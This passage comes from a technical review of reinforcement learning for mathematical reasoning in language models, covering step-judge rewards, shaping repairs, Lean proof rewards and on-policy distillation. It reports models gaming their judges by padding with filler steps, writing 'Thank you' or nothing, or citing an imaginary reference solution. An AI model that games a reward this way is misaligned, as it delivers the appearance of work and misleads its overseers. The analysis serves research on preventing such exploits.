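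PRIME does not help with problems that the model never solves, because it filters out problems that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. It also does not guarantee policy invariance. The token rewards add up to the judge's score for the solution, which varies between solutions, whereas potential-based rewards would add up to the same amount for all of them. If the judge gives a wrong solution a 90 per cent chance of being right and a right one a 10 per cent chance, their scores are about +2.2 and −2.2. That gap is larger than the reward of 1 for being right. Updating the judge should make such errors rarer, but it is unknown whether the optimal policy stays the same.

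### Padding and repetition

Even an accurate judge's scores can make a bad reward if training adds them up. For the failed four-step attempt in the previous section, a perfect judge of the chance of success would give 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Each score measures the chance of success rather than how much the step changed it, so the scores add up to 1.4 even though the attempt failed. A model that reaches a promising position can collect high scores repeatedly by writing steps that keep it there.

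Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of a judge's step scores. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one solution, which had a return of 146, the sensible opening steps scored 0.93 to 0.98, and later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. These low scores were still positive, so every extra step increased the return. A correct answer added 5, and 39 more steps at 0.13 would have added slightly more.

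Accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 24.9 per cent before training to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data, and then fell further. Training on correct answers alone raised it to 30.6 per cent. Adding a judge that scored whole solutions rather than individual steps made no difference, probably because the program that checked the answers already supplied the same information more accurately.

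Gao and colleagues inserted nonsense and repeated steps into a solution. Common fixes for length, such as dividing the score by the number of steps or subtracting a fixed penalty per step, could still give the padded version a higher return than the original.

They proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces anything above zero with zero:

F_k = min(r_k − η, 0)

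With η = 0.8, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 become 0, −0.6 and 0. Filler steps can no longer add reward, but any added step may be penalised, which can favour solutions with fewer steps. *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two failures in GRPO, where adding up step signals can either inflate solution length or cut exploration short, depending on their sign.

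*Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next one:

F_k = r_k − r_{k+1}

The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing, since the answer check covers it. The three scores become 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.9. Adding more steps doesn't change the total, because their scores cancel.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but does not preserve the optimal policy. Its rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k, so each step is still credited with its own score. With a potential, that sum would depend only on the position before the step, which the step cannot change. Suppose one step scores 0.95 and leads to a right answer 70 per cent of the time, while another scores 0.55 and leads to one 75 per cent of the time. If a right answer earns 5, the first has an expected return of 0.95 + 3.5 = 4.45 and the second 0.55 + 3.75 = 4.30, so training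 favours the step less likely to lead to a right answer. Gao and colleagues prove that Delta bounds the return, which is enough to stop endless padding. The conversions described earlier, GRM and ADOPS, are designed to preserve the optimal policy as well.

The repairs stopped the collapse, but the gain over plain outcome rewards was small. With both repairs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.4 per cent, compared with 30.6 per cent for outcome rewards. Across six models, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when each model wrote its most likely answer. When the models sampled their answers at random, all six gained between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

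### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the problem comes from adding up the step scores. Judges work well for choosing among finished solutions. Given 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem from an existing model, the paper's judge picked a correct one 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for taking the most common answer. Researchers usually rank solutions by their lowest step score, since a single bad step can ruin a proof or calculation. Training normally adds the scores instead, so it optimises a different quantity from the one that works well for ranking.

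Their method, PURE, therefore values a solution by its worst remaining step. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Take a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and add five filler steps at 0.9 after it. The table compares the total score under different rules:

| Rule | Original solution | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.5 |
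| Average | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Filler still raises the average because it scores above the average. The minimum also assigns blame better. With the sum, the returns from the three steps are 2.0, 1.1 and 0.9, so the second step, which is the mistake, has a return of 1.1. With the minimum, the returns are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that fits into existing training code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, then adds up the results:

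rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, as in the experiments, the example comes to 0.201 without filler and 0.204 with it. Filler still raises the reward slightly, but far less than under the sum.

Cheng and colleagues trained their judge on PRM800K and used about 8,000 mathematics problems to train three models. When they summed the judge's scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. In one of their examples, the steps that planned a solution scored well, but the steps that carried it out contained errors. Summing the scores made the model more likely to plan and less likely to attempt the solution, so it learned to plan without solving anything.

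With the minimum, the same model trained stably for more than 200 steps. Runs that used the judge matched the MATH-500 accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30 per cent of the steps. This may not have reduced total compute, because a judge with 7 billion parameters had to score every solution.

These were the best average scores on the five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Answer check only | Judge only | Both |
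|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

"Both" means that the judge scored all the problems and the answer check covered only a tenth of them. This combination did best with every model, which suggests that even a few reliable outcomes help a lot. However, most of its lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had the largest average, comes from AMC 2023, a small competition set on which the combination scored 82.5 per cent and each reward alone scored 60.0. Without that benchmark, the combination's lead over the answer check shrinks from 5.0 points to about 0.6 for that model. For the other two models it stays near 3.5.

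The table also omits what happened later, because each figure comes from the best saved version of the model. In every run that used only the judge, the model eventually exploited it. For one model this happened at training step 270, when the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The judge scores each step without seeing what follows, so it gave these openings high marks even though no solution came after them.

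Taking the minimum of the step scores may add to this pressure, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. If each step independently scores 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 otherwise, the expected minimum is 0.83 for one step and 0.44 for ten. In another test, a badly chosen baseline penalised solutions with many steps, and the model put its whole solution into one enormous step.

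Using some answer checks did not prevent every failure either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the judge's scores in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365, and the collapse took only five updates. The program had accepted a few long, repetitive solutions because their final answers were correct, and the judge did not mark them down because its training data contained nothing like them.

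PURE deliberately changes the optimum. It maximises the expected score of the worst step, and in the combined runs, nine tenths of the problems had no reward that depended on the final answer. Its success therefore depends on the judge and on stopping or correcting training before the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A judge can score well on a test and still fail when used to train a model. PURE's judge had the best result reported at the time on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first error in a solution, yet models trained against it learned to write nothing. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues for evaluating judges by how well policies learn from them. Its method trains the judge to rank good steps above bad ones, including hard cases made without new human labels.

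### Letting the outcome decide first

Several methods from 2026 give the judge a smaller role. The simplest rewards good reasoning only when the answer is right. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a wrong solution gets 0, however short or fluent it is, and a right one gets a quality score based on how useful, sound and concise its steps are. This deliberately changes the optimum, to separate good right answers from poor ones. It can also raise the quality score while lowering accuracy, as the earlier example of a bonus for well-organised reasoning showed.

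*PAPO* (2026) normalises the outcome and process comparisons separately before adding them. The process comparison covers the quality of correct answers. During training, the share of groups in which it had any effect rose from about 30 to 70 per cent, and its contribution grew as more groups gave GRPO no signal of their own. Both *PAPO* and outcome-only training levelled off at an outcome reward of about 55 to 62 per cent, so the extra signal mostly distinguished between correct answers. In a comparison run that used only the judge, the training reward reached 1.0 by step 1,000 because the model had learned to get high scores from the judge whether or not its mathematics was correct.

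*ExpRL* (2026) instead uses the judge's reward and the outcome reward in separate stages. In the first stage, the judge compares each partial solution with a reference solution, and a segment earns a positive advantage only if it brings the solution closer to the reference than the previous segment did. This stage is meant to make successes common enough for the outcome reward to work. Training then switches to the ordinary outcome reward, so the final stage has the original optimum and the judge affects only where that stage starts.

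### Correcting the judge's bias towards wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the judge throughout training but limit what it can do for wrong answers. Their method, PROGRS, gives each solution a score S, which is an average of the judge's step scores with a deduction where neighbouring scores jump about. It then computes

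A = A_outcome + λS̃

A_outcome is GRPO's usual advantage. For a right answer, the bonus S̃ equals the judge's score S. For a wrong one, it is S minus the average S of all the wrong answers in the group. In one example, a model wrongly assumed that four variables were equal and then reasoned neatly to the wrong maximum. The judge gave this solution 0.736, and the wrong answers in its group averaged 0.643, so its bonus fell to 0.093.

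They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems and compared PROGRS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used only the outcome. The numbers in the headings are attempts per problem during training:

| Benchmark | Outcome only, 8 | Outcome only, 16 | PROGRS, 4 | PROGRS, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4% | 69.7% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 48.8% | 52.0% | 50.3% | 59.0% |
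| MinervaMath | 14.6% | 18.8% | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3% | 32.0% | 35.7% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.3% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

PROGRS did clearly better on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench with half as many attempts or fewer. The AIME results are too noisy to rank the methods. The comparison also leaves out the compute used by the judge, which had 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model it was judging. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS led on the same three benchmarks, but one of the outcome-only models scored 66.0 per cent on AMC 2023, compared with 57.0 for PROGRS.

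The centring matters most. Without it, the score on MATH-500 was 67.8 per cent, slightly below outcome-only training with the same number of attempts. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues say that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise, like the baselines described earlier. That would be true if they subtracted the average from every answer. But they subtract it from the wrong answers alone, and the gradient terms for those do not cancel:

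E[∇ log π over wrong answers] = ∇P(wrong) = −∇P(right)

Here the expectation counts right answers as zero. Subtracting an average μ from the wrong answers therefore adds about λμ∇P(right) to the update, which pushes the model further towards right answers. The PROGRS results fit this reading. With four attempts per problem, subtracting one average from all the answers, right and wrong, scored 63.8 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 74.1 per cent for PROGRS. If centring worked only by reducing noise, the two scores should have been much closer.

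PROGRS keeps right answers ranked above wrong ones within a group, provided λ is not too large. Dividing by the standard deviation puts right and wrong answers at least 2 apart, and S lies between 0 and 1, so any λ up to 2 preserves this order. This guarantee is weaker than policy invariance, because right answers still earn more when the judge scores them higher, so a less accurate policy can earn a higher average reward. In a group where every answer is wrong, the update depends only on the judge's scores, which makes some wrong answers more likely. It is unknown whether the optimal policy stays the same on a given set of problems.

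### A proof checker as the judge

In formal mathematics, a program can replace the judge. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a proof is a series of commands called *tactics*, each of which transforms what remains to be proved. Lean checks the whole proof and reports which tactics contain errors, and persuasive wording cannot make it accept an invalid step.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into step rewards. If the proof succeeds, every tactic gets 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the failing tactic and everything after it get −0.1. Later tactics count as failures even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on an invalid step.

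The method subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to GRPO's advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. This token usually names the tactic and so determines what kind of step it is. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, and another fails at its third tactic. GRPO gives every token of the failed attempt an advantage of −0.58. The first token of each of the first two tactics gets an extra −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and the first token of each later tactic gets an extra −0.35. The first two tactics are sound but still discouraged, only slightly less than the third. If all four attempts fail, the tactic scores of −0.05 and −0.1 are the only signal.

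Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, on 10,000 theorems. Before training, it proved 56.7 per cent of the problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean, within 64 attempts. Outcome rewards raised this to 57.9 per cent, and the combined rewards raised it to 59.2 per cent. On ProofNet, which has university-level problems, the rate stayed at about 19 per cent in all three cases. With 32 attempts, the combined rewards helped on both benchmarks. With a second prover and 64 attempts, the combined rewards gave 57.8 per cent on MiniF2F and 18.5 per cent on ProofNet, compared with 57.4 and 17.6 per cent for outcome rewards.

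These gains are modest, but they require almost no extra computation, since outcome-only training already runs Lean on every proof. Training on tactic rewards without the outcome reward reached only 56.8 per cent on MiniF2F, about where the model began. Summing the tactic rewards over the rest of the proof, as an ordinary return does, gave 57.5 per cent, less than the outcome reward alone, even though the step scores came from a sound checker.

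The effect on the optimal policy is again unknown. Kim and Yun note that one can write the tactic rewards of any single proof as changes in a potential that ends at zero. But the potential at the start then depends on how the proof turns out, whereas the theorem requires a fixed potential for each state. Kim and Yun present the idea as motivation for the design and say it guarantees nothing about the optimal policy.

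A sound checker also cannot measure whether a valid step is useful. In a failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model started with an equation that held for all integers. It wrote out nine special cases, such as a = 0 and b = 1, simplified them, and then called a tactic for integer arithmetic that cannot handle unknown functions. Lean reported an error only in the last step. The nine special cases were valid, so they received the milder penalty, although they brought the proof no closer to its goal.

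## Token-by-token signals from a teacher model

A step judge or a proof checker can mark a step as wrong, but its score does not show the model what to write instead. A stronger language model can do both. At every point in an attempt, it gives a probability for each possible next token. In *on-policy distillation*, a weaker model learns from the difference between those probabilities and its own.

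### How the teacher scores an attempt

Ordinary distillation trains one model, the student, on texts that another model, the teacher, has written. The student therefore practises only on openings that the teacher would write. If it later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it reaches a situation that its training did not cover, and its errors can compound. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher only scores it. Training then lowers the *reverse KL divergence*, which measures how far the student's probabilities π_S are from the teacher's, π_T:

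KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σₐ π_S(a|s) · log [π_S(a|s) / π_T(a|s)]

Here s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the sum covers every possible next token a. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. It is "reverse" because the average follows the student's probabilities rather than the teacher's. A simple implementation looks only at the token that the student wrote and gives it the reward

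r = log π_T(a|s) − log π_S(a|s)

Averaged over the student's possible tokens, this reward is minus the divergence.

Suppose the student has to work out 2 + 3 × 4 and adds before it multiplies, writing "5 × 4 = 20" in three tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| × 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| = 20 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |

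The first token, where the mistake happened, receives nearly all the penalty. The wrong answer, 20, even gets a small reward because it is the right continuation of "5 × 4".

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows the same pattern in a student model's real attempt at a question. The question was how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The correct answer was zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning received penalties, but the wrong final answer did not.

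The teacher can score the student's attempt in a single pass, which takes far less time than writing an answer. The attempt does not have to be complete, because no reward depends on how it ends.

Thinking Machines Lab used a discount factor of zero, so each token's reward doesn't depend on what follows. The lab found no practical benefit from a higher factor, but leaving out later tokens can lead to a worse policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) gives a two-step problem in which the student and teacher disagree only after one of the possible first choices. The token-by-token update gives the first choice no credit and settles on a policy with an expected reward of 1/3. The full gradient, which includes later disagreement, reaches 2/5.

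### What the reported savings compare

In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 400,000 solutions written by a stronger model. The smaller model scored 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on roughly 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70 per cent.

The lab estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than continuing ordinary distillation would have, but it does not give a comparison with reinforcement learning here. The lab did not run the extra distillation, but extrapolated from earlier progress that reaching 70 per cent would take about 2 million prompts. The factor is 9 if the teacher's solutions already exist and 30 if the teacher has to write them first.

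The lab cites results from the Qwen3 developers to compare distillation with reinforcement learning. From a similar starting point, their reinforcement learning run reached 67.6 per cent on the same test in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800. Neither GPU-hour figure includes the compute used to make the teacher.

That omission matters most for the largest claimed saving, a factor of 50 to 100. In that experiment, the lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps. But the teacher existed only because of the reinforcement learning run, so learning the skill for the first time would take more training with distillation than with reinforcement learning alone.

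The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which distillation can then copy. A designer still has to decide which model learns from the sparse reward and which learns from the teacher.

Distillation is useful when a model with the desired behaviour already exists. After Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant on its internal documents, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 per cent. Distillation from the version before this training raised that score to 83 per cent, and the score for knowledge of the documents rose from 36 to 41 per cent.

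### A model as its own teacher

The best available model has no stronger teacher to learn from. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, get around this by using the same model in both roles. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets the student attempt a problem and then adds feedback f to the prompt, such as a program's error message. The model scores the original attempt again with this feedback in view. Each possible token's advantage is

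A = log [π(a | x, f, text so far) / π(a | x, text so far)]

where x is the original question. Like RICL, the retrospective critic described earlier, this measures how hindsight changes the probability of an action. SDPO uses the change as a training signal at every token.

In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and its code included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model found the tokens that set the end of the range less likely, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly changed. The method needs another pass through the text but no extra attempts.

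The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8 per cent accuracy with SDPO and 41.2 per cent with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right. For these tasks, SDPO gave the teacher a correct attempt from the same group. These are the best accuracies within five hours of training:

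| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO did better than GRPO overall, but much of its lead comes from chemistry with one of the two models. In biology, it did worse with both models.

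Some of the gain on programming came from the richer feedback rather than from scoring tokens separately. When Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an attempt the average of SDPO's advantages for that attempt, the method still beat GRPO. Giving each token its own advantage improved it further.

SDPO can also learn before the model has solved a problem even once, which GRPO cannot. In one test, the model trained on one hard programming problem at a time while trying to solve it. On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling and 35.6 per cent for a long conversation with the same feedback. The feedback was good enough to improve the next attempts even though, on most of the hard problems, the model never succeeded when it answered again with one round of feedback in the prompt.

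How well SDPO works depends on how well the model can use feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 series, SDPO did worse than GRPO. The teacher also needs to change slowly or not at all. When it used the student's latest parameters at every step, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent before training eventually diverged. Teachers that stayed fixed or lagged behind the student reached about 49 to 51 per cent.

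### When the teacher's target matches the outcome reward

On-policy distillation replaces the original reward with the teacher's probabilities, whereas shaping adds to the original reward. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But this protects the designer only if the teacher behaves as the designer wants. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the objective amounts to maximising the teacher's log-probability plus a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied, neither of which depends on whether an answer is correct.

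To see when the two targets coincide, take a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards good answers but penalises distance from a reference model π_ref:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a policy that reweights the reference model's answers by their reward, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

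Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy being trained, and it is best when π = π*. This kind of reinforcement learning is therefore already a form of distillation, with π* as the teacher. Replacing it with an actual teacher keeps the same target only if that teacher equals π*. This requires that

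- the teacher is optimal for the same outcome reward,
- its training used the same reference model and the same β, and
- it has no information that the student lacks.

The student must also be able to represent the teacher's policy. These conditions will rarely hold exactly when the teacher differs from the student in size or model family.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning beyond Teacher* that distillation from any teacher is equivalent to regularised reinforcement learning with the reward log(π_T/π_ref) and β = 1. Every teacher is therefore the right target for some reward, but that reward may differ from the task's reward, so the teacher may still be unsuitable for the task.

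Even a teacher that meets all the conditions makes mistakes. Suppose the reference model is right 20 per cent of the time, a right answer earns 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of being right rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, from 0.25 to 1.85, so the ideal teacher is right 65 per cent of the time. A student that wrote only the teacher's right answers, in the same proportions, would have a divergence of log(1/0.65) ≈ 0.43 from the teacher, while an exact copy would have a divergence of zero. Distillation therefore favours the copy, even though it is wrong about a third of the time and the other student is never wrong. Regularised training with β = 0.5 also favours the copy, but the outcome reward alone favours the student that is always right. With β = 0.1, the ideal teacher would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the conflict would almost disappear.

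Yang and colleagues try to get past the teacher by multiplying its implied reward by a number λ greater than 1. The target then satisfies

log π = λ log π_T + (1 − λ) log π_ref + constant

In the example, λ = 2 has the same effect as halving β and raises the success rate to 93 per cent. This works because the teacher and the reference model differ only in how often they are right. If they also differ in style, or if the teacher has learned an unwanted behaviour, λ magnifies those differences too.

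For a large teacher and a small student, Yang and colleagues therefore recommend using the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning as the reference. *D²-OPD* (2026) explains that if the teacher is optimal relative to this earlier version, the log-ratio between the two reflects each token's long-run value under the reward the teacher trained on. Differences that already existed between the large and small models then drop out of the reward.

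### A better teacher can still give a harmful update

A teacher may be imperfect but still better than the student. Moving towards it ought to help, yet Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step that reduces the reverse KL divergence can lower the student's expected reward. For example, take a single choice among three actions. The last column gives the change in each of the student's probabilities per unit of step size, for an idealised update known as the natural gradient:

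| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.33 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −1.10 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | +0.77 |

The teacher's expected reward is 0.505, higher than the student's 0.35. But the teacher almost never picks the mediocre action, so the update mainly moves probability away from it, and most of that probability goes to the bad action. The student's expected reward therefore falls by about 0.22 per unit of step size.

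The dip would be temporary in this example, because a student that eventually matched the teacher would also earn 0.505. The dip matters more when training stops early or the teacher keeps changing, as in self-distillation.

Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, which averages over the teacher's likely tokens instead of the student's. Each probability then changes in proportion to the gap between the two models, here by +0.40, −0.49 and +0.09, and expected reward rises by 0.155. They prove that small steps like this improve the student whenever the teacher is better on average, provided the update does not change which states the student visits. DistIL also gives earlier tokens credit for later disagreement between the models. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1 per cent with DistIL, 73.0 with SDPO and 71.1 with GRPO.

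### A teacher that has seen the answer

A self-teacher is better than the student only because it has extra information, which breaks the third condition above. Suppose a problem has an algebraic solution and a geometric one, and the trainer shows the teacher one of them at random. The teacher begins with "Let" 95 per cent of the time after seeing the algebraic solution, and with "Draw" 95 per cent of the time after seeing the geometric one. The student sees neither solution, so the best it can do is use each opening half the time, which still leaves an average divergence of 0.49 from the teacher.

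Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that such a remainder is unavoidable. For the version of the loss that averages over the teacher's tokens,

self-distillation loss = achievable loss + I(next token; hidden information)

The achievable loss compares the student with the average of all possible teachers. The last term, the *mutual information*, measures how much the teacher's next token depends on information the student lacks. No change to the student can reduce this term, so Yang and colleagues call the objective ill-posed.

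This remainder doesn't change the average update, which still points towards the average teacher. But each update also pulls the student towards the particular solution that the teacher saw. Once the student is close to the average teacher, these pulls make up most of each update. The student can follow them only by memorising which solution goes with which problem, or by writing as if it could see the solution.

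Yang and colleagues observed this in a model that answers questions about images. After self-distillation with worked solutions, the model began to mention a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one answer, its calculation contradicted this imaginary solution, and it began rechecking its work. These mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. With an ordinary external teacher, which had no hidden information, the divergence fell steadily instead of levelling off.

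Hidden information can also make the student lose useful habits. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, points out that a teacher that already knows the answer has no reason to deliberate. A student that copies the teacher's confidence may stop checking its work, although it still needs to. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise warns that such training can suppress verification and self-correction in reasoning models.

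SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues attribute to the loss of filler such as "Hmm" and "Wait". This is plausible for their tasks, where accuracy mostly rose, but on harder problems some of these words may introduce a check that finds an error.

The form of the information given to the teacher makes a large difference. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and gave the teacher either a reference solution or a critique of the student's attempt. Given a reference solution, the teacher lowered the probability of nearly every token the student had written, even in a fully correct attempt, because the reference used different wording and a different approach. The critique copied the student's correct steps and replaced the wrong one, which concentrated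 the penalty at the mistake.

Average accuracy was 35.8 per cent with the critique, 30.6 with the reference solution and 19.7 with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the best saved version of the model. The critique came from a 32-billion-parameter model that had access to the reference solution, so this was not self-teaching in the strict sense.

Hidden solutions are not always harmful. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 738 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. GRPO left the model unchanged because there were no successes to learn from. DistIL, whose teacher saw the solutions, improved the model on most of their benchmarks.

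### When the only extra information is a correct attempt

Often a trainer has no error message or reference solution, only the model's own attempts and a pass or fail for each. *Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) argues that self-distillation fails in this setting. A correct attempt is a weak guide, since it may contain detours or mistakes that happened not to matter. If several attempts are correct, each produces a different teacher. The student then does best by matching a weighted average or a normalised product of the teachers, depending on the direction of the divergence. Shan and colleagues point out that this compromise need not correspond to any workable solution.

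Suppose one correct attempt calls the unknown x and another calls it n. If each teacher always used the name from the attempt it was given, the average would use each name half the time, and the student would switch between them within a solution. But the teachers' predictions also depend on what the student has written so far. Once the student has introduced n, even a teacher given the x version will probably continue with n. The target can therefore be incoherent, but this argument doesn't show that it usually is.

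In their experiments, all five ways they tried of adding a self-distillation loss to GRPO did worse than GRPO alone. This conflicts with SDPO's results on science questions, where the teacher was also given only a correct attempt as guidance. Agrawal and colleagues also found that SDPO outperformed GRPO on those questions. The experiments differ in their tasks, and SDPO replaces GRPO's advantages instead of adding a second loss. The claim that self-distillation fails in this setting is therefore too general, though the gains do not carry over to every set-up.

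### Adding the outcome reward back

The most direct fix is to reward correct answers and use the teacher as the reference model. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the optimum is then the teacher's distribution reweighted towards answers with higher reward. In the earlier example, with β = 0.5, this would raise the success rate from the teacher's 65 per cent to 93 per cent. The target is sound, but the added reward is as sparse as before. When Shi, Ermon and colleagues added GRPO's loss to distillation in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026), average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose only from 64.71 to 64.75 per cent.

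*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) instead weights each of the teacher's tokens by the student's advantage for that token. The student then becomes more likely to use tokens that would raise its expected reward and less likely to use tokens that would lower it. The paper proves that this raises average reward, whereas plain distillation can raise or lower it. The method still needs an estimate of those advantages, which brings back the problem of credit assignment.

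### The verifier sets the direction and the teacher the size

Yang and colleagues' own repair, RLSD, keeps GRPO's advantage A and lets the teacher adjust only its size. For each token they compute

w = (π_T / π_S)^sign(A)

and multiply A by this weight after limiting it to between 0.8 and 1.2. In a correct attempt, tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does get more credit. In a wrong attempt, they get less blame. The weight is always positive, so the teacher can never turn credit into blame. The teacher needs to see only the final answer, not a worked solution.

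Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on five benchmarks that combine images and reasoning:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.49% |
| Self-distillation with worked solutions | 52.49% |
| SDPO | 52.74% |
| GRPO plus self-distillation | 52.91% |
| GRPO | 53.86% |
| RLSD | 56.18% |

RLSD's lead is surprisingly large for such a small intervention. At the start, the trainer mixes the weighted and ordinary advantages equally, so the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10 per cent. The weighted advantage's share then falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, and the rest of the run is plain GRPO.

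This fading also matters for the target, because the teacher can flip the sign of the average update even though it cannot flip the sign of any single update. Suppose the student chooses equally often between option a, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and option b, which succeeds 55 per cent of the time, while the teacher assigns 60 per cent probability to a. GRPO's average advantages are about −0.05 for a and +0.05 for b. With RLSD's starting settings they become +0.04 and −0.05, so the update favours the worse option. Once the teacher's influence has faded, the ordinary update can correct this.

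Shan and colleagues use a similar division of labour in SC-GRPO. They measure the divergence D between the student and a copy of it that has seen a correct attempt, then multiply GRPO's advantage at each token by D/(D + c), where c is roughly the 75th percentile of the divergences in the batch. Tokens where the two barely differ get almost no weight. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and agent tasks, they report an 8.1 per cent improvement over GRPO. Each training step took 2 to 13 per cent longer on the two tasks they timed.

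If every attempt in a group fails, SC-GRPO rewards attempts for differing from a randomly chosen failure. This acts as an exploration bonus, and in those groups the correctness check no longer determines the direction of the update.

### Deciding when to trust the teacher

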